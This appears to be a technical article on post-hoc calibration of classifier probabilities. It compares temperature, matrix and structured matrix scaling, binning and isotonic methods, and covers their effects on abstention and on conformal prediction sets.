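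Changing predictions can also improve accuracy. On the film reviews, matrix scaling reduced the error by about one percentage point, or 22 of 2,210 sentences. A difference that small could be chance, but if a network systematically favours some classes, correcting this requires a map that can change predictions. Keeping accuracy fixed protects against a bad fit, and this protection matters most when the calibration set is small relative to the number of classes.

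### Calibration error and refinement error

A correction can leave every predicted class unchanged and still do harm, as Chidambaram and Ge's constant confidence did. A proper loss measures this harm, and splitting the loss into two parts shows what a calibration map can and can't improve.

For a classifier f, let C be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same output as X. The expected value of a proper loss, also called the risk, is then

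Risk(f) = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)].

The calibration error, E[d(f(X), C)], measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true frequencies. The refinement error, E[e(C)], is the loss that remains when the stated probabilities equal those frequencies. For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and e is the entropy. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance and e(C) is Σ_k C_k(1 − C_k).

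This split is old, but Berta and colleagues found a way to write it that refers directly to post-hoc calibration:

refinement error = min_g Risk(g∘f)

calibration error = Risk(f) − min_g Risk(g∘f)

Here g∘f means applying the map g to the outputs of f, and the minimum is over all possible maps. The best map replaces each output with the class frequencies among the inputs that receive it. Nobody can fit this map exactly, because a search over all functions would memorise the calibration set. Temperature scaling is an attempt to approximate it by searching a family of maps with one parameter.

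The earlier example with two margins shows how close it can get. Half of the inputs had a confidence of 0.982 and an accuracy of 88%, and the other half had a confidence of 0.881 and an accuracy of 80%. (Assume that the accuracies are the same whichever of the two classes the network predicts, and that both classes are equally common.) The table splits the log loss for four versions of this classifier:

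| Version | Log loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.513 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| Best temperature, T = 1.79 | 0.438 | 0.005 | 0.434 |
| Confidence of 0.84 on every input | 0.440 | 0 | 0.440 |
| Probability of 0.5 for both classes | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The single temperature removes about 94% of the calibration error. The best map that uses only the network's outputs would give confidences of 0.88 and 0.80, removing the rest of the error and lowering the loss to 0.434.

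Temperature scaling does not change the refinement error because it is invertible. For example, squaring the probabilities at T = 2 and rescaling them to sum to one recovers the originals. More generally, if h is any invertible map, applying g∘h⁻¹ to the transformed outputs gives the same result as applying g to the original ones. The minimum error over all maps g is therefore the same.

If h merges outputs, the merge can't be undone, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise. The version with a confidence of 0.84 on every input merges the two halves, which differ in accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is slightly higher than that of the temperature-scaled version, which is not perfectly calibrated. Merging everything gives the base-rate forecast in the last row, which is also perfectly calibrated but useless. The base-rate forecast's loss minus a classifier's refinement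 error is called sharpness, which here is 0.693 − 0.434 = 0.259. Sharpness measures how much information the classifier's outputs add to knowing how common each class is.

Temperature scaling preserves both accuracy and refinement error, but other maps can preserve one without the other. Swapping the names of two classes can ruin accuracy, but it leaves the refinement error unchanged because the swap is invertible and a calibration map could undo it. Giving every prediction the same confidence preserves accuracy but increases the refinement error.

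### A case where one temperature is enough

When the margins of two classes are normally distributed, as in the idealised case above, a single temperature can remove all of the calibration error. Berta and colleagues worked out both errors for the model behind that case. In this model, the two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The classifier computes the log-odds of the first class as w·x, and the ideal weights are w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ.

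Two numbers describe the classifier. Its weight norm, √(wᵀΣw), is the standard deviation of its log-odds within a class, and it determines how extreme the probabilities are. Its expertise is

a = wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw),

which measures how well the direction of w separates the classes. Multiplying the weights by a positive number changes the norm but not the expertise. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The refinement error also depends only on the expertise, and the calibration error is zero exactly when the norm equals the expertise.

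Take a classifier with expertise 2 and weight norm 4, which is the earlier case with m and s both equal to 4. Its error rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. The norm is twice the expertise, so a stated probability of 0.982, for instance, should be 0.881. Halving the weights, which is the same as setting T = 2, removes all of the calibration error. Numerical integration gives these values for log loss:

| T | Weight norm | Error rate | Log loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
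| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 15.9% | 0.432 | 0.076 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.356 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 4 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.407 | 0.051 | 0.356 |

Reducing the error rate or the refinement error would require turning the weight vector in a better direction, which is done through training. With an expertise of 3, for example, the error rate would be 6.7%.

The result needs strong assumptions. Besides the conditions on the data, the classifier must be better than chance, and the temperature must be the true optimum, which can only be estimated from a finite calibration set. A neural network's inputs don't have to be normally distributed, but its log-odds must follow such a pair of normal distributions. Off-centre data and unbalanced classes both require an additive constant, and with more than two classes the same analysis leads to matrix scaling. Real logits may not follow any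 of these patterns, so the analysis explains how a single temperature could be enough but doesn't show that it is enough for a given network.

### The ranking of inputs can change

Within one input, the order of the classes is fixed. The order of different inputs by confidence is not, once there are three or more classes. Consider input A with logits (2, 0, −10) and input B with logits (3, 0, 0):

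| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence on A | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Confidence on B | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The network predicts the first class for both inputs at both temperatures. At T = 1 it is more confident about B, and at T = 2 it is more confident about A. The order reverses at about T = 1.44.

This happens because confidence depends on the logits of all the classes, and the temperature determines how much each one matters. On B, the top logit is 3 above each of the next two. On A, it is only 2 above the second, but the third is much lower. At low temperatures, only the closest competing class matters, so inputs rank by the margin between the two highest logits, and B ranks above A. At very high temperatures, inputs rank by how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, and A ranks above B.

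With two classes, confidence always rises with the margin between their scores, so scaling can't change how examples rank by confidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on when reasoning models should decline to answer, notes this for questions with two options.

Temperature scaling can change how examples rank by confidence while leaving refinement unchanged, because the refinement result concerns the whole probability vector and confidence is only the largest number in it. The full vectors for A and B contain the same information at either temperature. Keeping only the top probability discards part of that information, and the temperature affects which part.

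### Abstaining when confidence is low

The ranking of inputs by confidence matters in selective classification, where a classifier handles the inputs it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier handles, and lowering it should lower the error rate on those inputs.

Even if the ranking stays the same, a fixed threshold will select different inputs after calibration. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 at T = 2. A hospital that files scans above 0.99 would now file only those whose original confidence was at least 0.9999. It should want this stricter selection if the network was overconfident. If the hospital instead wants to file the most certain 60% of scans, it can move the threshold, and with two classes calibration won't change which scans it files.

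Good calibration doesn't mean that a model gives its correct predictions higher confidence than its wrong ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A is perfectly calibrated, while B has an ECE of 0.4. But an investor who acts only on B's predictions at 0.6 never makes a mistake, whereas no confidence threshold can separate A's errors from its correct predictions.

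How much a better ranking could help depends on the classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all of its correct predictions before any wrong ones. If overall accuracy is a and coverage c is the fraction of inputs accepted, the ideal classifier's accuracy on those inputs is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. A classifier with 80% accuracy could therefore handle 80% of inputs without error, and at 90% coverage it could be right on about 89% of the inputs it accepts. Real classifiers fall short, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and partly because their confidence ranks inputs badly.

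The evidence on whether temperature scaling narrows the gap to the ideal classifier is mixed. Galil and colleagues examined 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that it usually improved the ranking, often by a lot, as measured by the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, describe the same results more cautiously, saying that the ranking improved for some models and worsened for others. Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs. They found that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most.

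These findings may be compatible. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, so the temperature reweights more competing classes, and the 523 networks differ much more in how they were trained. Still, T is fitted to minimize the log loss, so any effect on the order of the inputs is a by-product.

Cattelan and Silva therefore suggest choosing a temperature for abstention by measuring the error rate across all levels of coverage on held-out data. They also tested scores whose ranking doesn't depend on the temperature, such as the highest logit or the margin between the top two. The score they recommend is the largest logit after the logits have been centred on their average and divided by a measure of their overall size. Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, tuning this kind of score reduced their normalised measure of selective error by up to 62%, using at most one labelled image per class.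 One accurate network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had an error rate of at least 5% at every coverage when they used its ordinary confidence. After tuning, it could handle 55% of images with an error rate of 2%. These gains suggest that the logits often give a much better ranking than the top probability at any single temperature.

Some of the more flexible calibration maps worsen the ranking of inputs by confidence. Histogram binning gives every input in a bin the same confidence, so a system that must choose among them has to choose at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning or vector scaling for abstention, citing experiments in which both consistently harmed the ranking.

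*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that multiplying all logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, can make a method based on softmax confidence look better or worse at abstaining without changing the classifier's accuracy. Comparisons between such methods are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report how they chose the scale.

### Conformal prediction sets

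A classifier can also return several classes instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction builds a set of classes for each input so that the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs labelled examples that the network didn't train on, and it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as those examples. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are miscalibrated, but those probabilities affect the size of the sets.

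Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested three ways to build the sets. LAC includes every class whose probability exceeds a threshold. APS adds classes in order of probability until their sum reaches a threshold, which is meant to give hard inputs larger sets and so make the coverage more even. RAPS is a version of APS with a penalty for classes far down the list. In each case, the labelled examples determine the threshold. Average set sizes for a target of 90%, before and after temperature scaling, were:

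| Dataset and network | T | LAC | APS | RAPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

The sets contained the true label at a rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target in every case. But calibration made the APS sets for two of these networks more than 70% larger. The increase did not come from a few extreme images. For the CIFAR-100 network, about a third of the images received larger sets, about half received sets of the same size, and the rest received slightly smaller ones.

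APS sets can grow when the temperature rises. Suppose the threshold comes from a hard example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, whose true class is the third. The threshold is the sum up to that class, 0.90. An easy new input with probabilities of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 then gets a set of one class. At T = 2 the threshold drops to 0.84, but the easy input's top probability drops to 0.65, so it takes three classes to reach the threshold. LAC would give this input a single class at both temperatures.

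Dabah and Tirer proved that raising T always lowers the APS threshold. The prediction sets grow if typical inputs lose more probability from their top classes than the hard examples that set the threshold do. They showed that this is likely under simplifying assumptions, but it doesn't happen for every input.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, independently found the same pattern. They tried six calibration methods, two of them applied during training, on a CIFAR-100 network, and all six made the APS and RAPS sets larger. Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 8.8% to 3.6% and raised the average APS set from 4.9 to 6.7 classes. Lower temperatures made the sets smaller. For one ImageNet network, reducing T from 1.3 to 0.5 shrank the average set from 20 classes to 5. With a different network, sets grew again at temperatures of 0.2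 and below, because the computer rounded small probabilities to zero.

*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) reports that calibrated networks gave smaller sets. This doesn't contradict the findings for APS, because the paper applies one threshold to the individual class probabilities, as LAC does. With such a threshold, the temperature affects the sets only when it changes how a class on one input ranks against a class on another.

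Along with larger sets, calibration gave APS and RAPS more even coverage across classes in Dabah and Tirer's experiments. For the CIFAR-100 network, in the 5% of classes where APS coverage was furthest from 90%, the average deviation fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. LAC showed no clear trend. An overconfident network's APS sets can thus be small partly because they include the true class too rarely for some classes.

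Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures. The first, fitted in the usual way, gives the probabilities that people see. The second is used only to build the prediction sets, and the engineer picks it by plotting set size and class coverage against T on the calibration data. Using a second temperature adds almost no computation, since both rescale the same stored logits.

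## When is a more flexible mapping better?

A single temperature cannot lower confidence on some inputs while raising it on others, or correct a network's bias towards a particular class. Maps with more parameters can do both, but more parameters must then be estimated from the same calibration set. If that set is too small, the map overfits and makes the probabilities on new inputs worse.

### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

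In vector scaling, each class has its own multiplier v_k and its own constant b_k:

p_k = exp(v_k z_k + b_k) / Σ_j exp(v_j z_j + b_j)

If a network gives "cat" too much probability on average, adding a negative constant to the "cat" logit corrects this. Matrix scaling uses the full map Wz + b, where the off-diagonal entries of W let the logit of one class affect the corrected logit of another. For example, a high logit for "husky" could reduce the corrected logit for "wolf".

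Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the matrix formula to the logarithms of the probabilities. For each input, these differ from the logits by the same amount for every class, so the method is nearly the same as matrix scaling. It mainly adds a penalty on large off-diagonal entries and large constants. All three methods can change the predicted class.

| Map | Parameters for k classes | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
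| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector | 2k | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix or Dirichlet | k(k + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

### The case for simple maps

The best-known warning against matrix scaling comes from the 2017 benchmark. On CIFAR-100, a single temperature reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and vector scaling reduced it to 1.32%, but matrix scaling raised it to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues also noticed that the multipliers from vector scaling were nearly equal, so the method more or less reduced to a single temperature. They concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional" and expected any map with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small calibration set, even with a penalty.

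The failure of matrix scaling is weak evidence for this conclusion. Temperature scaling is a special case of matrix scaling, so the best possible matrix is at least as good as the best temperature. That matrix was hard to find because the fit had to estimate 10,100 parameters from 5,000 images.

A rule of thumb from classical statistics shows how much this costs. Fitting p parameters to n examples by log loss adds about p/(2n) to the expected log loss on new data, compared with the best map in the family. A more flexible family is worth using if its best map beats the simpler family's best map by more than the extra cost. For the calibration sets of the 2017 benchmark, the rule gives these costs:

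| Calibration set | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, 25,000 images | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 20 |

(The rule assumes many more examples than parameters, so the last two figures for matrix scaling show only that the fit is hopeless.)

The measured losses are consistent with this. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the log loss was 2.56 with matrix scaling and 1.04 with temperature scaling. For the same network design on CIFAR-10, where matrix scaling has only 110 parameters, its loss was slightly lower than temperature scaling's, at 0.205 against 0.210. Matrix scaling was also slightly better on the five-grade film reviews, where it had 30 parameters, fitted on 1,101 sentences.

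Vector scaling's nearly equal multipliers are better evidence that a single temperature is enough for those networks. But vector scaling can't detect errors that depend on pairs of classes, and ECE ignores every class except the predicted one. A temperature-scaled CIFAR-10 network failed Kull and colleagues' class-by-class test, which suggests that some of the remaining miscalibration is specific to particular classes.

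### Why simple data can need a complicated map

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, argue that the usual maps are too simple even for textbook data. Suppose that there are two classes and that a classifier's logit x follows a normal distribution within each, with means m₊ and m₋ and standard deviations s₊ and s₋. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the true log-odds of the positive class as

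a x² + b x + c, where

a = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²)

b = m₊/s₊² − m₋/s₋²

c = log(s₋/s₊) + m₋²/(2s₋²) − m₊²/(2s₊²).

If the two standard deviations are equal, as in the earlier idealised case, the squared term disappears and Platt scaling is exact. For unequal spreads, take means of 2 and −2 and standard deviations of 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class. The true log-odds are then −0.375x² + 2.5x − 0.81:

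| Logit | Stated probability | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The classifier is underconfident at a logit of 2, where the right temperature would be 0.74, and overconfident at a logit of 4, where it would be 1.25. Temperature scaling leaves a logit of 0 unchanged.

With k classes, the same calculation gives a map containing the products of all pairs of logits. If the classes have equal covariance matrices, the products cancel and matrix scaling is enough. Otherwise the map has k³ + k² + k parameters, which is more than a million for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues therefore tested the quadratic map only on two-class problems, where it has three parameters. They used 104 tabular datasets, seven types of model and three splits of each dataset, for a total of 2,184 experiments. Quadratic scaling reduced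 log loss by 0.0181 on average, compared with 0.0154 for Platt scaling and 0.0142 for plain temperature scaling. Its advantage over every other method was statistically significant and appeared mainly on the larger calibration sets.

However, temperature scaling with a little of the uniform distribution mixed in reduced log loss by 0.0167, more than Platt scaling did. Guarding against extreme probabilities therefore helped about as much as adding a parameter. Real logits are also not normally distributed, so although the theory gives a reason to try more flexible mappings, experiments are needed to show whether they help.

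### Structured matrix scaling

For more than two classes, Berta and colleagues looked for a map that behaves like temperature scaling when data are scarce and like matrix scaling when they are plentiful. Their method, structured matrix scaling, begins by fitting a temperature. It then multiplies the rescaled logits by

W = I + diag(v) + M

and adds the constants b. Here v adjusts each class's own multiplier, and M has zeros on its diagonal and contains the effects of one class on another. If v, M and b are all zero, only the temperature remains. The fit minimises

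log loss + (k/n)‖b‖² + (k/n)‖v‖² + (k(k − 1)/n)‖M‖²,

where n is the number of calibration examples and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The penalties pull all three groups of parameters towards zero, and so towards plain temperature scaling.

With 10 classes and 1,000 examples, the penalty weights are 0.01 for b and v and 0.09 for M. With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, they are 0.02 and 1.98, which leaves the off-diagonal entries little freedom. As n grows, all the weights approach zero and the method approaches ordinary matrix scaling. Fitting the temperature first matters because the effect of a penalty depends on the size of the logits. Otherwise, the same penalty would affect a very confident network and a less confident one differently.

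Dirichlet calibration also penalises the off-diagonal entries, but its penalty weakens as their number grows. Berta and colleagues searched for good settings on 33 datasets and found that a penalty that strengthens as the number grows generally works better. On 32 other datasets, the tuned settings had no real advantage over setting every adjustable constant to one, so the researchers kept the simple version shown above.

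They then ran 1,365 experiments on tabular data, with seven types of model, 65 datasets that have more than two classes and three splits of each. The average changes were:

| Map | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Vector, no penalty | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| Vector, with penalties | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix, no penalty | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
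| Dirichlet | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Structured matrix | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

As the number of parameters grew, log loss got worse without penalties but improved with the new ones. Matrix scaling without a penalty made results worse on almost half of the datasets. When the researchers ranked the methods on each dataset, structured matrix scaling beat all the others by a statistically significant margin. Temperature scaling was not significantly better than no correction at all.

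This is strong evidence that the right penalties can control overfitting, but several features of the benchmark limit how far it applies to neural networks. Only two of the seven model types are neural networks. The others are logistic regression, random forests and three kinds of boosted decision trees. The calibration sets were also unusually large, each as large as the training set, because they combined the held-out predictions from eight rounds of cross-validation. An engineer who sets aside a tenth of the data has much less data for fitting a matrix. Dirichlet calibration might also have done better with a penalty chosen for each dataset, as its inventors recommend. Berta and colleagues used the default penalty because Dirichlet calibration already took about 70 times as long to fit as their own method.

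On image networks, the gains over a single temperature were mostly small. These are some of the changes in log loss:

| Dataset and network | Temperature | Structured matrix | Matrix, no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | −0.149 | −0.155 | −0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | −0.023 | −0.080 | −0.077 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.608 | +35.361 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | −0.970 | +28.982 |
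| CIFAR-100, LeNet | −0.134 | −0.273 | +8.204 |

For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the temperature alone achieved 99% of the improvement. LeNet is the exception on both datasets, perhaps because a weaker network makes more systematic errors between classes. On ImageNet, the researchers tested only vector scaling because a full matrix would have had more than a million entries. With penalties, vector scaling reduced log loss by 0.002 more than a temperature did for both networks. Without penalties, its log loss was higher than with a temperature by 0.042 for one network and 0.032 for the other, close to the 0.04 that the rule of thumb gives for 25,000 images.

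These results partly support the claim from 2017. On most of these image networks, temperature scaling achieves nearly all of the improvement with a single parameter. The prediction that penalties would not prevent overfitting was wrong, since structured matrix scaling did not overfit even with 10,100 parameters. Structured matrix scaling looks like the better default for tabular data with a large calibration set, if the predicted class is allowed to change. For a modern image network, temperature scaling remains a reasonable choice because a more flexible mapping would improve little on it.

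### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Step functions can correct errors of any shape. For a two-class problem, histogram binning sorts the calibration examples by their stated probability and divides them into B bins, usually with equal numbers of examples. It then replaces every probability in a bin by the observed frequency:

corrected probability = (positive examples in the bin) / (all examples in the bin)

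Histogram binning takes B parameters, one for each bin, plus the boundaries of the bins. Isotonic regression finds the boundaries itself and requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises. Suppose six examples have stated probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and labels of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The labels fall from 1 to 0 after the second example, which breaks the rule. The algorithm averages neighbouring values until no fall remains, which gives corrected probabilities of 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

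If a single example contradicts a predicted probability of zero or one in this result, the log loss becomes infinite. For this reason, isotonic regression had the worst log loss of any method on the tabular benchmark, although its Brier score was competitive with that of a well-fitted temperature.

With more than two classes, the usual extension treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, fits one step function per class, and divides the results by their sum. On ImageNet, 25,000 calibration images contain about 25 positive examples of each class. With 15 bins of equal size, each bin holds about 1,667 images, so even if all 25 positive examples fall into the top bin, the corrected probability is only 1.5%. Every image in that bin gets the same value for the class, regardless of the network's original confidence. This helps explain why histogram binning more than doubled the classification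 error on ImageNet.

Dividing by the sum can also change a probability that was already correct. If the three step functions for an input return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the final probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, even if 0.6 was exactly the right frequency for the first class's original score. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem among ten common faults of existing methods.

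In the 2017 benchmark, the ranking of the two step-function methods depended on the measure. Histogram binning had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 15 of the 19 cases, which Guo and colleagues took as further support for simple maps. But histogram binning had a higher log loss in 17 of the 19. Both methods had a higher log loss than temperature scaling in every case.

Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, repaired both faults of the one-class-against-the-rest approach. They fit a single increasing function g for all classes, which pools the data, and they choose it to minimise the log loss after the division:

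p_k → g(p_k) / Σ_j g(p_j)

If g(p) = p^(1/T), this formula is temperature scaling. The new method instead allows g to be any increasing step function, so it never reverses the order of two classes, although it can make them tie.

Across 75 image and text models, the new method had the best average rank by log loss on five of the seven datasets. Isotonic regression fitted class by class had the worst rank on five of the seven, below even the uncorrected models. Temperature scaling did best on Food-101, a set of food photographs. On Yelp reviews, where each class has many examples, matrix scaling without any special penalty did best for 77% of the models. The new method is slower because its fit no longer has a single minimum and relies on a random search. It took about 15 minutes on ImageNet, while temperature scaling finished in seconds.

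Arad and Rosset also tried a method that fits the combined probability of the top class, the top two classes and so on. It often had the lowest ECE but ranked much worse by log loss. They attribute the worse ranking to probabilities near zero.

### More than one temperature

A map can also gain flexibility without changing any predicted class. One approach mixes three versions of the output:

p = w₁ softmax(z/T) + w₂ softmax(z) + w₃/k

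The last term is the uniform distribution over the k classes, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, which leaves three free parameters. Each term keeps the classes in their original order or ties them, so the mixture keeps the order too. The uniform term caps confidence, which a temperature alone cannot do. For example, if 2% of labels are wrong at random, even the clearest image should not get a confidence much above 0.98.

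Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, give every input its own temperature. A small neural network receives the ten largest logits in descending order and returns T. It has two hidden layers of five units each, which makes 91 parameters whatever the number of classes, and it learns by minimising the Brier score on the calibration set. Because the logits arrive in sorted order, the temperature depends on their pattern and not on which classes they belong to. (Others, such as Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, compute the temperature from the classifier's internal features.)

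Tomani and colleagues report these ECEs, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Original | One temperature | Mixture | Temperature for each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 12.96 | 3.64 | 2.11 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 6.39 | 2.17 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 6.13 | 1.97 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 2.98 | 5.91 | 2.94 | 1.43 |

On MobileNetV2, a single temperature almost doubled the ECE, and the mixture only returned it to its uncalibrated level. This network probably needs higher confidence on some inputs and lower confidence on others. On ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, the three-parameter mixture performed almost as well as the small network, and the remaining differences of 0.03 to 0.05 points are too small to be meaningful. The differences between methods also shrink under a measure based on a proper loss. For DenseNet-169,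 that measure improved by 0.39 with one temperature, 0.42 with the mixture and 0.43 with a temperature for each input.

The best map again depends on the number of calibration examples. On average across five ImageNet classifiers, the small network had a lower ECE than the single temperature or the mixture with 2,500 calibration images. With 1,250 images, it had the highest ECE. The single temperature's ECE was about 70% of the small network's, and the mixture's was about 40%.

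### Calibrating only the predicted class

If users need only the confidence, calibration does not need a separate function for each of 1,000 classes. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) replaces the 1,000 problems with one, predicting whether the network is right, in an approach called "Top-versus-All". Each calibration example consists of the confidence s and a label c, which is 1 if the network was right and 0 if it was wrong. Any two-class method can work on these pairs.

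Treating calibration as a single binary problem, whether the predicted class is correct, solves the shortage of positive examples. If a network is right on 80% of 25,000 images, this problem has 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, while calibrating each class separately leaves 25 positive examples per class. The predicted class cannot change, because the method corrects its confidence only after the network has chosen it. For histogram binning with B bins, the number of parameters falls from about 1,000 × B to B.

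The approach also changes how temperature scaling works. Instead of the usual log loss, the fit minimises

−[c log s + (1 − c) log(1 − s)].

This loss directly penalises the network's confidence when its prediction is wrong. The usual loss rewards probability on the true class, which lowers confidence in the wrong class only because the probabilities must sum to one.

The average ECEs, in per cent, show how much the step functions gain:

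| Dataset and networks | Original | Temperature | Binning, class by class | Binning, top class | Isotonic, class by class | Isotonic, top class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 6.04 | 4.65 | 9.56 | 1.02 | 5.33 | 1.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 15.26 | 2.65 | 7.49 | 0.55 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4.40 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 0.52 | 3.60 | 0.77 |
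| MNLI (text, 3 classes), RoBERTa | 9.22 | 5.72 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

With the new formulation, histogram binning went from one of the worst methods on ImageNet to the best. The gains were largest when there were many classes.

ECE overstates the quality of histogram binning because it ignores how much information the bins discard. With a single bin, this method would give every input the network's average accuracy as its confidence, which is how Chidambaram and Ge got a nearly perfect ECE. The paper itself recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression for anyone who needs to rank predictions. The results for temperature scaling on text also look odd. On DynaSent, a three-class sentiment dataset, the ECE of the RoBERTa models fell only from 16.1% to 12.1%. A well-chosen temperature can usually bring average confidence close to accuracy, so the search for T may have stopped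 too early, as it did in other public code.

The approach discards the probabilities of the other classes and, according to *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, is not expected to improve stricter kinds of calibration. It suits a hospital that files scans when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, but a doctor who wants the probability of the second most likely disease needs a mapping that corrects the whole probability vector.

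The same paper also tested vector scaling with a penalty that keeps the multipliers close to 1. Together, the penalty and the new loss reduced the average ECE of the ImageNet vision transformers to 2.0%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary vector scaling. For one residual network, this version began to outperform a temperature fitted with the same loss at about 15,000 calibration images.

### Guarantees without assumptions about the data

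Benchmarks measure how a map performed on particular datasets. Some maps also have a provable limit on calibration error that holds for every network and every data distribution, provided only that the calibration examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same source.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee for two-class problems. Let h(X) be the corrected probability. A marginal guarantee promises that

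|P(Y = 1 | h(X)) − h(X)| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − α, where the probability covers both the calibration set and the new input. A conditional guarantee promises that, with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration set, the gap is at most ε for every value that h can take. Suppose that a map outputs 0.2 for 90% of inputs, when the true frequency is 0.3, and 0.8 for the other 10%, when the true frequency is 0.6. For nine inputs in ten the gap is 0.1, which is enough for a marginal statement with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1. A conditional statement needs an ε of 0.2, because it has to cover the rare output too.

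Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that histogram binning can have such guarantees, but temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot. To see why, suppose that a map's outputs are continuous, so no two inputs ever get exactly the same probability. Now consider two ways the labels could arise. In the first, each label is a fresh toss of a fair coin. In the second, the label for each possible output was fixed in advance by a coin toss, so the true frequency at each output is 0 or 1. A calibration set contains each output at most once, so it looks the same in both cases. Predicting 0.5 for every input is exactly right in the first case and wrong by 0.5 everywhere in the second. A guarantee for all distributions has to cover both cases, so more data cannot bring the error bound ε down to zero.

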